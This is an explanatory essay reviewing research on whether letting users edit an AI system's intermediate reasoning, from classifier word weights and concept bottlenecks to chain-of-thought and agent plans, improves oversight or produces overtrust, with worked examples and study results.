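# Does letting users edit an AI system's intermediate reasoning improve oversight or breed overtrust?

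## What does it mean to edit an AI system's reasoning, and what would count as better oversight?

Many AI systems produce intermediate reasoning, which is anything a person can read between the question and the answer, such as word weights, detected concepts, written steps or plans. For example, a program that sorts mail keeps a list of words with a weight for each, and a chatbot may write several paragraphs of working before it gives a result. In some systems the user can also edit this reasoning, and the system then computes its answer again.

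Without editing, a user who spots a bad assumption has to write a new prompt and read through the new output and its reasoning. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to shorten this cycle in *Interactive Reasoning*. Designers also hope that editing will improve oversight, a person's ability to notice that a system is wrong and correct it or reject its answer. It is hard to tell whether it does, because editing could also lead people to trust the system more than it deserves.

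### What users can edit

In the simplest case, users edit the weights a classifier gives to words. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a prototype called EluciDebug that looks like a mail program. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants mail from her colleague Bob to go to a sports folder if it mentions hockey, to a project folder if it concerns their joint work, and otherwise to a folder for Bob. She has too few old messages to teach a classifier the difference by example. EluciDebug shows the words the classifier uses, with bars for their importance to each topic, and the user can add a word, remove one, or drag a bar up or down. The classifier counts how often each word occurs in each folder. Dragging up the hockey bar for "stanley" adds imaginary occurrences of the word to the hockey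 count, so the classifier rates the next message containing it as more likely to be about hockey.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a bird classifier made of two networks. The first predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a photograph. The second uses only those predictions to pick one of 200 species. If the first network labels a brown wing as black, the user can correct the attribute and run the second network again, which the literature calls an intervention. This is appealing because many people can name a wing's colour without knowing the species. In the experiments, however, the researchers simulated the corrections by looking up the true values in the dataset, rather than having people make them.

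In a language model, the reasoning that users can edit is text. A chain of thought is the text the model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning trace is that text, or a summary of it, as the user sees it. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physics, in which weights of 10 and 6 newtons hang from one string over frictionless pulleys. The model assumed that the weights were at rest or moving at constant speed. That gave a tension of 10 newtons from one weight and 6 from the other, which the model averaged to 8. The user rewrote the faulty part to say that the heavier weight pulls the lighter one along, so both accelerate together under a net force of 4 newtons. On its next attempt, the model found the correct tension of 7.5 newtons.

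That edit works less directly than Alice's bars. The software compares the old text with the new, highlights the changed passage, removes most of the text after it, and has a second language model rewrite the result as a new prompt. In another design, *Co-CoT* (2025), the model prints numbered steps before the final answer, along with a question about whether to change any of them. The user might reply, for example, that step 2 should start from another assumption. Hippo, the prototype by Pang and colleagues, draws the chain as a tree whose branches the user can add to, rewrite, delete or regenerate.

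Agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can produce plans for users to edit. Magentic-UI, an agent presented in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), lists its intended steps before it acts. If asked for a laptop charger, it might plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only microsoft.com officially sells that charger can change the step and press "Accept Plan". This edit supplies a fact the agent lacked rather than correcting its logic. An agent can still carry out a good plan badly, so *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people working with an agent of this type, scored plan quality and the accuracy of the actions separately.

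These are all called editing, but they differ in ways that affect how far evidence about one applies to another. The system calculates its answer from weights and concepts, so an edit to them enters the calculation directly. An edited sentence or plan goes back to a language model, which generates new text that may not reflect the edit.

### Edits that last

A correction to the bird classifier affects only one photograph, so the next photograph with the same problem needs the same correction again. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory to avoid this repetition. The model stores each correction with an internal encoding of the image, and automatically reapplies the correction when a new image's encoding is close enough to the stored one.

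Alice's edits last from the start, since a new word weight applies to all her later mail. In Magentic-UI, an accepted plan governs one task, but the user can have the system turn the finished task into a saved plan and reuse it. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of systems that classify text or answer questions, groups the ways of making a lasting change by whether the correction alters the model's parameters, its training data or the training process.

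A lasting edit applies a user's mistakes, as well as her corrections, to later decisions. Suppose Alice gives "stanley" a heavy weight because of ice hockey's Stanley Cup, and the firm then hires a man named Stanley. His mail starts going to the sports folder, and she may not realize that her edit is the cause. Kulesza and colleagues saw this danger and gave EluciDebug an undo button with no limit on how far back it goes, but undo helps only users who notice the damage.

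### Trust, reliance and the feeling of control

Automation researchers usually treat trust as an attitude. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, follows earlier work in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. For a system that gives answers, this means believing it is more accurate than it is.

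Overreliance, the behaviour that corresponds to overtrust, is accepting an answer when it is wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject automation that works, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call disuse. Editing allows a small version of disuse, in which a user needlessly changes a step that was fine.

Automation bias, a term older than language models, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and look less hard for evidence against it. Even users who say they are deeply sceptical of a system can over-rely on it in this way, for example when they are tired.

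Illusory control is the feeling of steering an outcome that one's actions do not affect, or affect less than one thinks. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, deliberately created the conditions for it. Their participants corrected the boxes an image system had drawn around objects, and the researchers led some of them to believe that the system was learning from the corrections. The system never changed, but participants thought it grew less accurate as the session went on. People who worked with a text classifier, whose accuracy was also constant, thought it improved, so perceived accuracy can evidently change when actual accuracy does not.

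The choice of measure therefore matters. A trust questionnaire measures an attitude, usually over a whole session, so someone can rate a system six out of seven for trust and still reject the one absurd answer it produces. Agreement with wrong answers measures what people do when they should object, but someone who rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer and loses all the right ones. Final accuracy measures how often the person and system together are right, but it can be high because the system was already good and the user did nothing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tests how people respond to flawed chains of thought about moral judgements, treats trust, agreement and reliance as separate outcomes.

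In an experiment reported in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), users rated a new format for a model's reasoning more highly, but there was no sign that it helped them judge the answers. Eighty people checked a language model's solutions to four maths word problems, two solved correctly and two not. One group saw self-contained, cross-linked steps and the other saw an ordinary chain of thought. The linked steps scored higher for usefulness and ease of use, while trust barely differed (6.13 against 6.03 on a seven-point scale). People with the linked steps judged 62% of the answers correctly, against 68% in the other group, a gap that chance could explain.

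Both of Schröppel's groups could send corrections, so the comparison tests the layout more than the ability to edit. The study of Hippo has a similar limit because its comparison interface was also editable. A clean test would give two groups the same trace, editable for one and read-only for the other, but few experiments with language models do this. The baseline also matters. In a task from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people told two similar sparrows apart 73% of the time unaided and 82% of the time when they saw only the model's predicted label. Comparing people who use an editable model with unaided people would therefore risk crediting the editing with a nine-point gain that comes from seeing the label.

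If editing makes the answers better, people ought to trust the edited answers more, so a rise in trust is not in itself a bad sign. To find overtrust, a researcher has to ask people how accurate they think the answers are and compare that with how accurate the answers actually are.

### From an edit to a better answer

An edit helps only if the user notices an error and corrects it, and the system then acts on the correction. The user's trust afterwards should fit the result. Any of these can fail even when the others succeed.

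Users need subject knowledge to notice errors in a model's reasoning. The pulley error is obvious only to someone who remembers that unequal weights on one string accelerate, and Zhou and colleagues accept that their method suits expert or semi-expert users better than general ones. Corrections can also introduce errors. One of their appendix cases, a conversation without direct editing, concerns a graph of a power source's voltage against its current. The correction wrongly stated that a steeper line means a smaller internal resistance, when it means a larger one. The model adopted the false rule and still reached the answer marked correct, so a count of final answers would record a success.

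Even a concept model can fail at uptake, which means acting on a repair. Koh and colleagues trained one version of their x-ray grader with so much weight on the final grade that its internal "concepts" drifted from their human meanings. When they put in the true concept values, the grader's error rose slightly. For language models, much depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer.

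Some arithmetic shows how the links combine. The numbers are an invented illustration and come from no experiment. Let e be the system's error rate. The user detects a fraction d of the errors and writes a correct repair for a fraction r of those, and the system takes up a fraction u of the correct repairs. The user also raises false alarms, marking a fraction f of the right answers as wrong, and each needless edit has a chance h of spoiling the answer. If a failed repair simply leaves a wrong answer wrong, the error rate after editing is

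e(1 − d·r·u) + (1 − e)·f·h

The left-hand term counts the errors that survive, and the right-hand term counts the errors that the user has introduced.

With e = 0.2, d = 0.6, r = 0.6 and u = 0.9, 20 of 100 answers are wrong. The user notices 12 of them and repairs about 7 correctly, and the system acts on about 6.5 of those repairs. With f = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the user also edits 8 of the 80 right answers and spoils 2.4. Accuracy rises from 80% to about 84%, a net gain of four answers from 20 edits. If the user edits right answers more often and those edits are more likely to mislead the system, with f = 0.2 and h = 0.5, 8 right answers are spoiled and accuracy falls to about 78.5%, below the 80% the system achieves without edits.

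The better the system, the less an editor can improve it. If the more careful user edits a system that is right 95% of the time, and the other numbers stay the same, accuracy drops to about 93.8%. Editing breaks even for this user at an error rate of roughly 8.5%. u and h probably also rise together, because a system that follows edits closely will follow the mistaken ones too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model may accept a wrong correction and build a justification around it.

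The formula leaves out the user who spots an error, cannot fix it and discards the answer, which is still oversight. It also leaves out trust. A user whose edits have improved the answers may still overtrust them, for example by assuming that all 20 edits worked and estimating the accuracy at 95% when it is 84%.

### Two expectations

The case for optimism about editing starts with information that users have and the system lacks, such as local facts, the client's actual wishes, or an unstated condition in the question. Users can add this information at the step where it is missing, without writing a new prompt. People also read more actively when they can change a text than when they can only approve it, so they should catch errors more easily. And because the system recomputes immediately after an edit, users see which steps affect the result. Over many edits, they should learn where the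 system is strong and where it is weak, and their trust should come to roughly match its reliability.

The worry is that editing comes too late, because an edit box helps people correct an error they have already found but doesn't help them find it. Fluent steps look as if someone has checked them, so people may fix a surface detail, feel that they have examined all the reasoning, and miss the mistake that determines the answer. They may also defend the result because they worked on the text and regard it as partly their own. If the displayed reasoning had little to do with how the system reached its answer, their edits influence the answer less than they appear to, but a firm can still report that a human reviewed the output.

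## Do people who correct a classifier's explanations make it more accurate?

Researchers have long tested these expectations on text classifiers, whose intermediate reasoning is often a list of words that anyone can read and change. In the best-known experiment, novices who edited such a list got a more accurate classifier than novices who could only sort messages into the right folders. Other experiments found no gain in accuracy, or a loss, and the best-known result is less clear-cut than its headline figures suggest. This evidence applies to language models only by analogy, but it shows in detail what ordinary users do when they can change how a system reaches its answers.

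### From printed emails to sliders

*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) examined what users would tell a learning system if nothing restricted their feedback. Until then, a user who disagreed with a prediction could normally say only that it was wrong, or what the right one was. The researchers gave 13 students without computer science backgrounds printed emails from the public Enron archive. Each printout showed the folder a classifier had chosen and the reason, given as a rule, a list of keywords or a similar earlier message. The students could cross things out and write whatever they liked.

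Participants made 331 suggestions. More than half asked the classifier to use different words, and another 12% asked it to give a word more or less weight. The researchers judged that existing algorithms could incorporate about half of the suggestions. Many of the others relied on knowledge that word counts don't capture. For example, one student argued that a message belonged under company news because it came from the chairman.

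The students disagreed with the classifier 28% of the time. Judged by how the original owner had filed the messages, they were right in 22% of all cases and wrong in 6%, so about one objection in five was mistaken. Their corrections brought accuracy to 71% or 72%, whichever kind of explanation they saw. The two algorithms behind the explanations had scored 60% and 75% on the full set of messages, which suggests that the students helped only the weaker algorithm. The comparison is rough because each student saw only some of the messages.

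Three years later, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) named the approach and presented a working prototype in *Explanatory Debugging*. In each cycle of explanatory debugging, a system explains a prediction and the user corrects the explanation to change the system. Their program, AutoCoder, sorted passages from research transcripts into categories such as "seeking information". In all four versions, users could highlight words as reasons for a category and delete reasons that looked wrong. One version had only these features. A second also explained more of the program's logic, for example by listing words whose absence had affected a prediction. A third instead showed how confident the program was in each prediction and how often it used each category. The fourth included all of these features.

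Seventy-four people with no machine learning experience each tried two versions. The researchers compared the resulting classifiers with ones that learned from the categories people had changed but not from their reasons. The reasons reliably improved accuracy only in the version with output information, by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. In the other versions, many changes lowered accuracy, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

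People edited best when they could see the state of the predictions. Adding explanations of the classifier's logic to the same screen removed the benefit, perhaps because it confused them. The confidence display may also have encouraged automation bias, since one participant said it helped them decide when they were unsure and another felt obliged to agree with the program.

In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) studied where users got stuck. Eleven pairs of students spent 40 minutes repairing a mail classifier using sliders for about 6,000 words. On average, a pair ran into 29 obstacles and filed 16 messages. In 40% of the obstacles, the students could not decide which word or message to change, and in 28% they could not work out how changes affected the other predictions. One pair set the word "resume" to "required"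 and then wondered why the prediction had not changed.

Other changes had far too large an effect. When a pair worked on one folder at a time, that folder came to dominate the predictions, and a few changes could wrongly send dozens of messages to it. The study could not measure accuracy objectively, because the pairs were sorting other people's mail and had to guess where the owners would have put it. Kulesza and colleagues report that in a later experiment on less subjective material, users who marked important words achieved higher accuracy than users who only labelled messages.

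### How EluciDebug works

EluciDebug, the mail prototype with adjustable bars, addressed several of these obstacles. Kulesza and colleagues wanted its explanations to describe the model truthfully and completely without overwhelming the user. They also wanted users to be able to make corrections in the same display that explained a prediction. Each correction was meant to take effect and show its consequences immediately, and users were meant to be able to undo it.

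The classifier started with ten automatically chosen words instead of thousands of sliders. Larger sets of up to fifty words had done no better in offline tests. Before adding a word, a user could see how many messages contained it. After each edit, arrows showed whether the program's confidence about each message had risen or fallen, and a grey background marked the messages whose predicted folder had just changed.

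The classifier is of a type called naive Bayes. For each new message, it gives every folder c a score and picks the folder with the highest:

score(c) = Pr(c) × the product, over all listed words w, of Pr(w|c)^f

Pr(c) is the folder's share of all the messages filed so far, and f is the number of times the word occurs in the new message. Pr(w|c) is the probability of meeting the word in that folder, which the classifier estimates as

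Pr(w|c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is the number of times the word occurs in messages already in the folder. p is a number of imaginary occurrences, usually 1, that prevents a word missing from the folder from reducing the whole product to zero. The sums run over every word on the list.

Dragging a word's bar upward raises the word's p. Suppose the list has 10 words, which occur 100 times in total in the hockey folder, and 2 of those occurrences are "stanley". With every p at 1, the probability of "stanley" in hockey is (1 + 2) / (10 + 100), or about 0.027. If the user drags the bar for "stanley" until its p is 12, the sum of the p values rises from 10 to 21 and the probability becomes (12 + 2) / (21 + 100), or about 0.116. If the word's probability in baseball is still 0.027, each "stanley" in a message now multiplies the odds of hockey by about 4.2, whereas before the edit it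 had no effect on them.

An edit of this kind would normally have less effect as the folder filled up. If the folder grew to ten times its size with the same mix of words, 12 imaginary occurrences would give a probability of only (12 + 20) / (21 + 1,000), or about 0.031. Kulesza and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the p values whenever the counts change, which keeps the probability at 0.116 in this example but also preserves the effect of mistaken edits.

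### Hockey against baseball

To test the design, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each had 30 minutes to make the program sort newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball as accurately as possible. They started with five sorted messages on each sport and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or a way to edit words, so they could teach the classifier only by putting messages in folders.

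On average, the editors added 34.5 words to the word list, removed 8.2, including most of the original ten, and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. They labelled 47 messages, compared with 182 for the labellers. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the messages on a topic and includes fewer others. The editors' classifiers reached 0.85 and the labellers' 0.77. Each action by an editor raised F1 by 0.34% on average, compared with 0.16% for a labeller.

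The editors also understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of understanding, against 10.4 for the labellers. Participants read 12 short messages and explained which topic a classifier would choose for each. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious link to a topic, where editors scored 6.8 out of 8 and labellers 2.8. However, only the editors could see a display of important words during the test, so part of the difference may come from reading answers off the display.

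The editors scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size, the Pr(c) in the formula. Labellers scored 0.6, and most people in both groups got none of these questions right. Yet folder size affects every prediction. If someone has filed 40 hockey messages and 10 baseball messages, the odds that a new message is about hockey start at 4 to 1, before its words are taken into account. EluciDebug displayed the folder sizes in a graph, but users could not change them with the word bars. One editor nevertheless said, "I felt in control of all the settings." A single remark is weak evidence, but it suggests how users could come to overestimate their control even when a system's explanations are true.

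Summaries of the experiment seldom mention a further result that favours the labellers. During the session, the program limited each labeller's classifier to the ten most informative words. Afterwards, the researchers recomputed everyone's classifier using all the words in the messages that person had labelled, but without the editors' changes to the word list. The labellers now scored 0.94 and the editors 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 the editors had reached with their edits and a short list. Half an hour of plain labelling, with a full vocabulary, therefore produced the best classifiers in the study. Because the new scores left out the edits, they do not show that unedited classifiers beat edited ones.

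Labellers never did better than editors for the same number of actions, so editing suits someone with few examples or little time. The bars may also have drawn people away from labelling. Three editors labelled no messages, while the least active labeller labelled 56.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of editing. The labellers saw no explanations, so the benefit could have come from seeing the explanations, editing them, or both.

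### When editing did not help

Results were less encouraging in news recommendation. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) describes YourNews, a site that builds a profile of each user from the most important words in the articles they read. Users could see their profile and add or remove words, and the recommendations changed immediately. In earlier research, where users had to wait for the next batch of news to see the effect of an edit, editing had improved poor profiles but typically harmed good ones. Ahn and colleagues expected immediate feedback to solve this by letting users learn from their mistakes.

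Ten graduate students gathered material for reports on school shootings and contaminated food, with an editable profile for one topic and a hidden profile for the other. *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization* (2007), a blog post, quotes the researchers' conclusion that all objective measures were lower on average with the editable profile, including the quality of the recommendations and the precision and recall of the information users collected. Users still preferred having control and trusted the system more for it. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate of the harm, but critics of editing fear this combination of greater trust and worse results.

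Inexperience does not explain every failure. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) studied 25 people who had taken machine learning courses or built models. Each received a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive from negative, using about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. The program presented 56 of the most informative features one at a time. For each, it showed the classifier's F1 score on another 100 reviews with and without that feature, and the participant decided whether to keep it. On average, participants removed 28.

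On those 100 reviews, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews not used in the editing, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Chance could explain the fall, and the researchers concluded that the editing had no significant effect on accuracy. But someone who judged the editing by the score on the screen would have seen a clear improvement and trusted the edited classifier too much.

Wu and colleagues then simulated such editing with different datasets, learning algorithms and amounts of training data. They again found no significant improvement on unseen reviews. In a few cases editing helped a poor classifier, but it was still worse than a good unedited one.

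These participants could remove words but could not add any or adjust their weights, so the results do not directly contradict those of EluciDebug. The amount of data also differed. EluciDebug's users began with ten labelled messages, and Wu and colleagues cite work by Raghavan and colleagues in which choosing words helped a classifier trained on at most 50 documents. Telling a classifier that "goalie" is a hockey word helps much more when it has been trained on ten messages than on hundreds.

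### How a sensible correction does damage

An edit that a user makes to correct the message on the screen applies to every message. The naive Bayes formula shows one way this can go wrong. In the worked case, raising p for "stanley" increased the denominator from 110 to 121 for all ten words, so each of the other nine lost about 9% of its probability in hockey.

Suppose a message never mentions "stanley" but contains five occurrences of other hockey words, and the classifier had put it in hockey with 60% confidence, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Five reductions of 9% lower the odds to about 0.93 to 1, so the message moves to baseball. EluciDebug would give it a grey background, but a user busy with another message could easily miss it among more than a thousand messages.

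In the film-review experiment, chance probably caused much of the loss in accuracy. With only 100 reviews, a few lucky classifications can move the score by several points. Adding or removing a feature changed the score by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, far more than one feature among thousands is likely to contribute. Anyone who follows such scores through 56 decisions will make some choices that suit those 100 reviews by chance and don't help with others. Wu and colleagues call such decisions local because people make them without considering all the available information.

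People who follow their own judgement instead of the score run a different risk, because a word's ordinary meaning can be a poor guide to what it predicts. In a companion experiment, 100 online workers decided whether a classifier should use particular words, and a word's emotional meaning influenced them about three times as much as the reported score. In a case study of sentiment classification, Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a positive product review, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A user who deleted the word because it sounds negative would appear to be fixing a mistake but would remove useful evidence.

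Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend that systems update their overall results after every adjustment, so that users can see the wider effect and undo it. This would help with the message that ended up in the baseball category. It would not have helped the film-review participants, who saw an updated score at every step and used it to guide their edits until it measured only how well the classifier did on those 100 reviews. A fair test needs correctly labelled examples that weren't used in the editing, which someone sorting her own mail rarely has.

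### The wider record

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey covers 15 studies. Many of the systems improved after correction, but the tests were often easy. Every study used English, most concerned text classification, and five used the newsgroup collection that supplied the hockey and baseball messages. That collection is full of accidental clues, such as individual writers' punctuation habits, and a simple clean-up program could remove some of them without human help. Four studies simulated the corrections instead of asking people to make them.

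The survey also gives reasons to expect smaller gains from editing outside such tests. In one study it covers, Smith-Renner and colleagues found that feedback brought only minor improvements when a model was already reasonably good, as would be expected when there are fewer errors left to fix. People tend to correct the few words that differ most from their expectations and ignore the rest. Lay people are also poor at adjusting weights by the right amount, which they must do when they move EluciDebug's bars.

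Even specialists can misread an explanation. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners use explanations to look for faults in an image classifier. Two-thirds succeeded, but some identified the wrong fault because they read the explanations as support for what they already suspected. The practitioners edited nothing, so the study did not test whether people can repair the errors they find.

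Corrections could directly change the model's parameters in only four of the 15 surveyed studies, all of which used naive Bayes. In the other 11, corrections changed the training data or the training process, so their effect depended on what the model then learned from them.

In naive Bayes the explanation is the calculation itself, so moving a bar changes the sum. How closely the program follows the edit still depends on its design. An earlier algorithm from the same research group combined the user's weight for a word with the classifier's own, and users became frustrated because the program didn't seem to follow their instructions. An edit can also change the sum without changing the classifier's answer, as the pair who set "resume" to "required" found, because thousands of other words count too.

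These classifiers therefore apply people's corrections almost fully, and deleting a word from a news profile or a film-review classifier likewise takes almost full effect. When accuracy did not rise in these experiments, the cause was probably the changes people chose to make.

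## Do people correct the right concepts when a model shows its intermediate judgements?

It is hard to judge whether people's changes to a word list are right, because nobody knows the correct weight for "stanley". Concept bottleneck models are easier to study. The bird classifier, for example, judges concepts such as wing colour and beak shape before it names a species. Researchers can check whether a sparrow has a striped chest, so they can count how often people correct a wrong concept and how often they change a right one to a wrong one.

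In the largest experiment of this kind, people changed wrong concepts far more often than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. Those who could edit the concepts showed no statistically significant advantage over those who could only read them.

### How an edit reaches the answer

The model has two networks. The encoder, g, turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of concept values, and the predictor, f, computes the answer from that list, so y = f(g(x)). When a user replaces one of the values, f runs again on the changed list.

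As an invented example, suppose a model distinguishes Savannah from Le Conte's sparrows using three concepts, each with a value between −1 (clearly absent) and +1 (clearly present). The predictor multiplies the value for a striped chest by 2, a white throat by 1 and a yellowish eyebrow by −2, then adds the results. A total above zero means Savannah. For one photograph, the encoder gives −0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so the total is −0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.7, and the model predicts Le Conte's. A user who can see the stripes sets the chest value to +1. The total becomes 2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, and the prediction changes to Savannah.

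In Koh and colleagues' experiments, an automatic procedure they call an oracle supplied the true values. The model graded knee x-rays for arthritis from 0 to 3, and correcting two of the ten concepts this way cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The researchers had used other x-rays to work out the order in which the oracle should correct the concepts.

The bird model needed several corrections before its accuracy rose much. Koh and colleagues called even that result optimistic, because it assumes experts never misjudge a feature and all birds of a species look alike. They thought a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but said only careful studies with people could show whether this is true.

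### Editable concepts against read-only ones

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani and colleagues studied 705 people and included the comparison that most research on editing lacks. Each person classified ten items. One group worked unaided, and a second saw the model's predicted label. A third saw the label and six concepts, shown as boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. The fourth could also click the boxes to switch concepts on or off, after which the model updated its label. The model was right on eight of the ten items, and participants were not told during the task whether their answers were correct.

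In the first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the second, 342 people had to tell the two sparrow species apart. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Unaided | Label only | Read-only concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
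| Birds, model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

In the email experiment, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than alone, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. In the bird experiment, people did reliably better than alone with either version that showed concepts, but not with the label alone, though the label had brought accuracy to 82% in a pilot with 14 people. The editable version did not reliably beat the read-only one in either experiment.

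The comparison with unaided people is less reliable for birds, because 130 unaided people failed an attention check and were excluded, compared with 19 in the read-only group and 9 in the editable group. The unaided people who remained were probably unusually attentive, so the experiment may understate how much the model helped.

For oversight, the two items that the model got wrong matter most. With emails, people who could read the concepts were right on 68% of these items, while people who saw only the label were right on 55%. Reading the concepts evidently helped people resist a wrong answer. People who could edit the concepts did not do reliably better on these items than those who saw only the label.

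On the birds that the model got wrong, people who could edit its concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall figures imply roughly 70% for unaided people, 55% for those shown the label and 50% for those shown read-only concepts. These figures suggest that the model's mistakes misled people and that editing partly reduced this effect. But each person saw only two such birds, and none of the differences is statistically reliable.

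### Which concepts people changed

People chose fairly well which concepts to edit, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Editing also went with higher accuracy on birds but not on emails. People were right on 88% of the birds for which they made an edit and 79% of the others, compared with 82% and 83% for emails. One reason may be that correcting the email concepts could hardly help the model. On the 1,000 test emails, it was right 92.3% of the time with its own concepts and about 93% of the time with the true ones. The bird model scored 81.4% with its own concepts and 100% on 59 test photographs with the true ones. The perfect score is partly due to the dataset, which gives every bird of a species the same concept values,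 but correcting the bird concepts could clearly help more.

About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird analysis, the editable group's accuracy rose to 86%, which was reliably above the label-only group's 79% but not reliably above the read-only group's 82%.

This analysis may favour the editable group, because it leaves out that group's least diligent people but keeps those in the other groups. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because leaving out the non-editors brought no similar gain with emails. This only partly answers the concern, since even careful people had little to gain from editing the email model.

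In this experiment, editing most clearly helped people accept the model's right answers. When Bogani and colleagues left out the non-editors, the remaining participants reliably beat the label-only group only on birds the model got right, by 91% to 85%. The paper attributes the overall improvement after this exclusion mainly to people resisting the model's errors, because accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on the birds the model got wrong and only from 89% to 91% on the others. But the model got four times as many birds right as wrong, so the birds it got right contributed more to the overall improvement.

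A further analysis suggests why. When the model named the right species but displayed wrong concepts, people with read-only boxes followed its answer less often as the number of wrong concepts rose, while people who could edit were hardly affected. Perhaps they fixed the concepts, saw that the answer stayed the same, and stopped worrying. The evidence for this is thin, because no such bird had more than two wrong concepts.

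Editing did not make people trust the model more. Average scores on an eight-question trust scale did not reliably differ between the label-only, read-only and editable groups in either experiment. On one question, people who used the controls agreed less than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice, with a median of 4 out of 7 against 5 for birds, and 3.5 against 4 for emails. Using the controls may have shown them how often the model got the concepts wrong. The questionnaire did not ask people to estimate the model's accuracy, so it could not show whether their trust was too high.

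### Skin specialists and blackjack players

The other main test with real users is less reassuring about trust. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues report two experiments. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten skin images showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model suggested a diagnosis and displayed 22 concepts, each with a slider. All 12 participants could edit the concepts, so there was no read-only group. Seven participants made 93 edits in total.

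The specialists agreed with the model 81.8% of the time on images they left unedited, although it was right on only 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues read this as overtrust. On images the specialists edited, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing brought trust closer to the model's accuracy.

But specialists probably edited where they already had doubts, so agreement would be lower on those images even if editing changed nobody's mind. The model may also have been right more than 70% of the time on the images that specialists saw no reason to edit. The agreement and accuracy figures together are better evidence of overreliance, because they imply that specialists agreed with roughly half of the model's wrong diagnoses, whether or not they edited.

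Furby and colleagues also report that agreement on the edited images rose to 78.1% after the edits, counting a match with either the first diagnosis or a later one. There were only two possible diagnoses, so any edit that flipped the model's answer guaranteed such a match. Agreement with the final diagnosis alone was still 65.6%. Specialists who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but the experiment had 12 people, too few to detect a modest benefit.

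In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and recommended a move. Half used a model that was right on 98.9% of test hands. The other half used a model that was right on 81.3%, because the researchers had weakened it by training it on aces and sevens with an unfamiliar design. Of the 52 players who could edit, 23 did.

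These players also got better at choosing which concepts to edit. Over successive games, they made fewer edits to concepts the model had detected correctly, but edited the incorrectly detected ones at a steady rate. In 160 of 243 cases, players set a slider to a middling value or moved it more than once, which Furby and colleagues interpret as exploring how the model would react rather than correcting it.

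On the moves where players edited, they agreed with the model's first recommendation 76.7% of the time and with its last 83.3% of the time, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. With the weakened model and no other aids, players who edited chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for those with read-only concepts. With the accurate model, players who edited did worse, at 83.8% compared with 91.0%. Each group had at most 13 people, so the figures are rough, but the pattern would be consistent with a nearly perfect model leaving editors few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones.

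Furby and colleagues call the rise in agreement with the accurate model a sign of overtrust. Following a model that is right 98.9% of the time is reasonable, but the players' edits tended to make its recommendations worse. Some players may have moved the sliders until the model recommended the move they already favoured, then taken its agreement as support. The experiment did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about using agreement to measure trust when people can change the model's recommendations.

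### When a correct edit has little effect

In the skin experiment, the specialists' edits mostly made the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relied on different concepts from the ones the specialists thought important.

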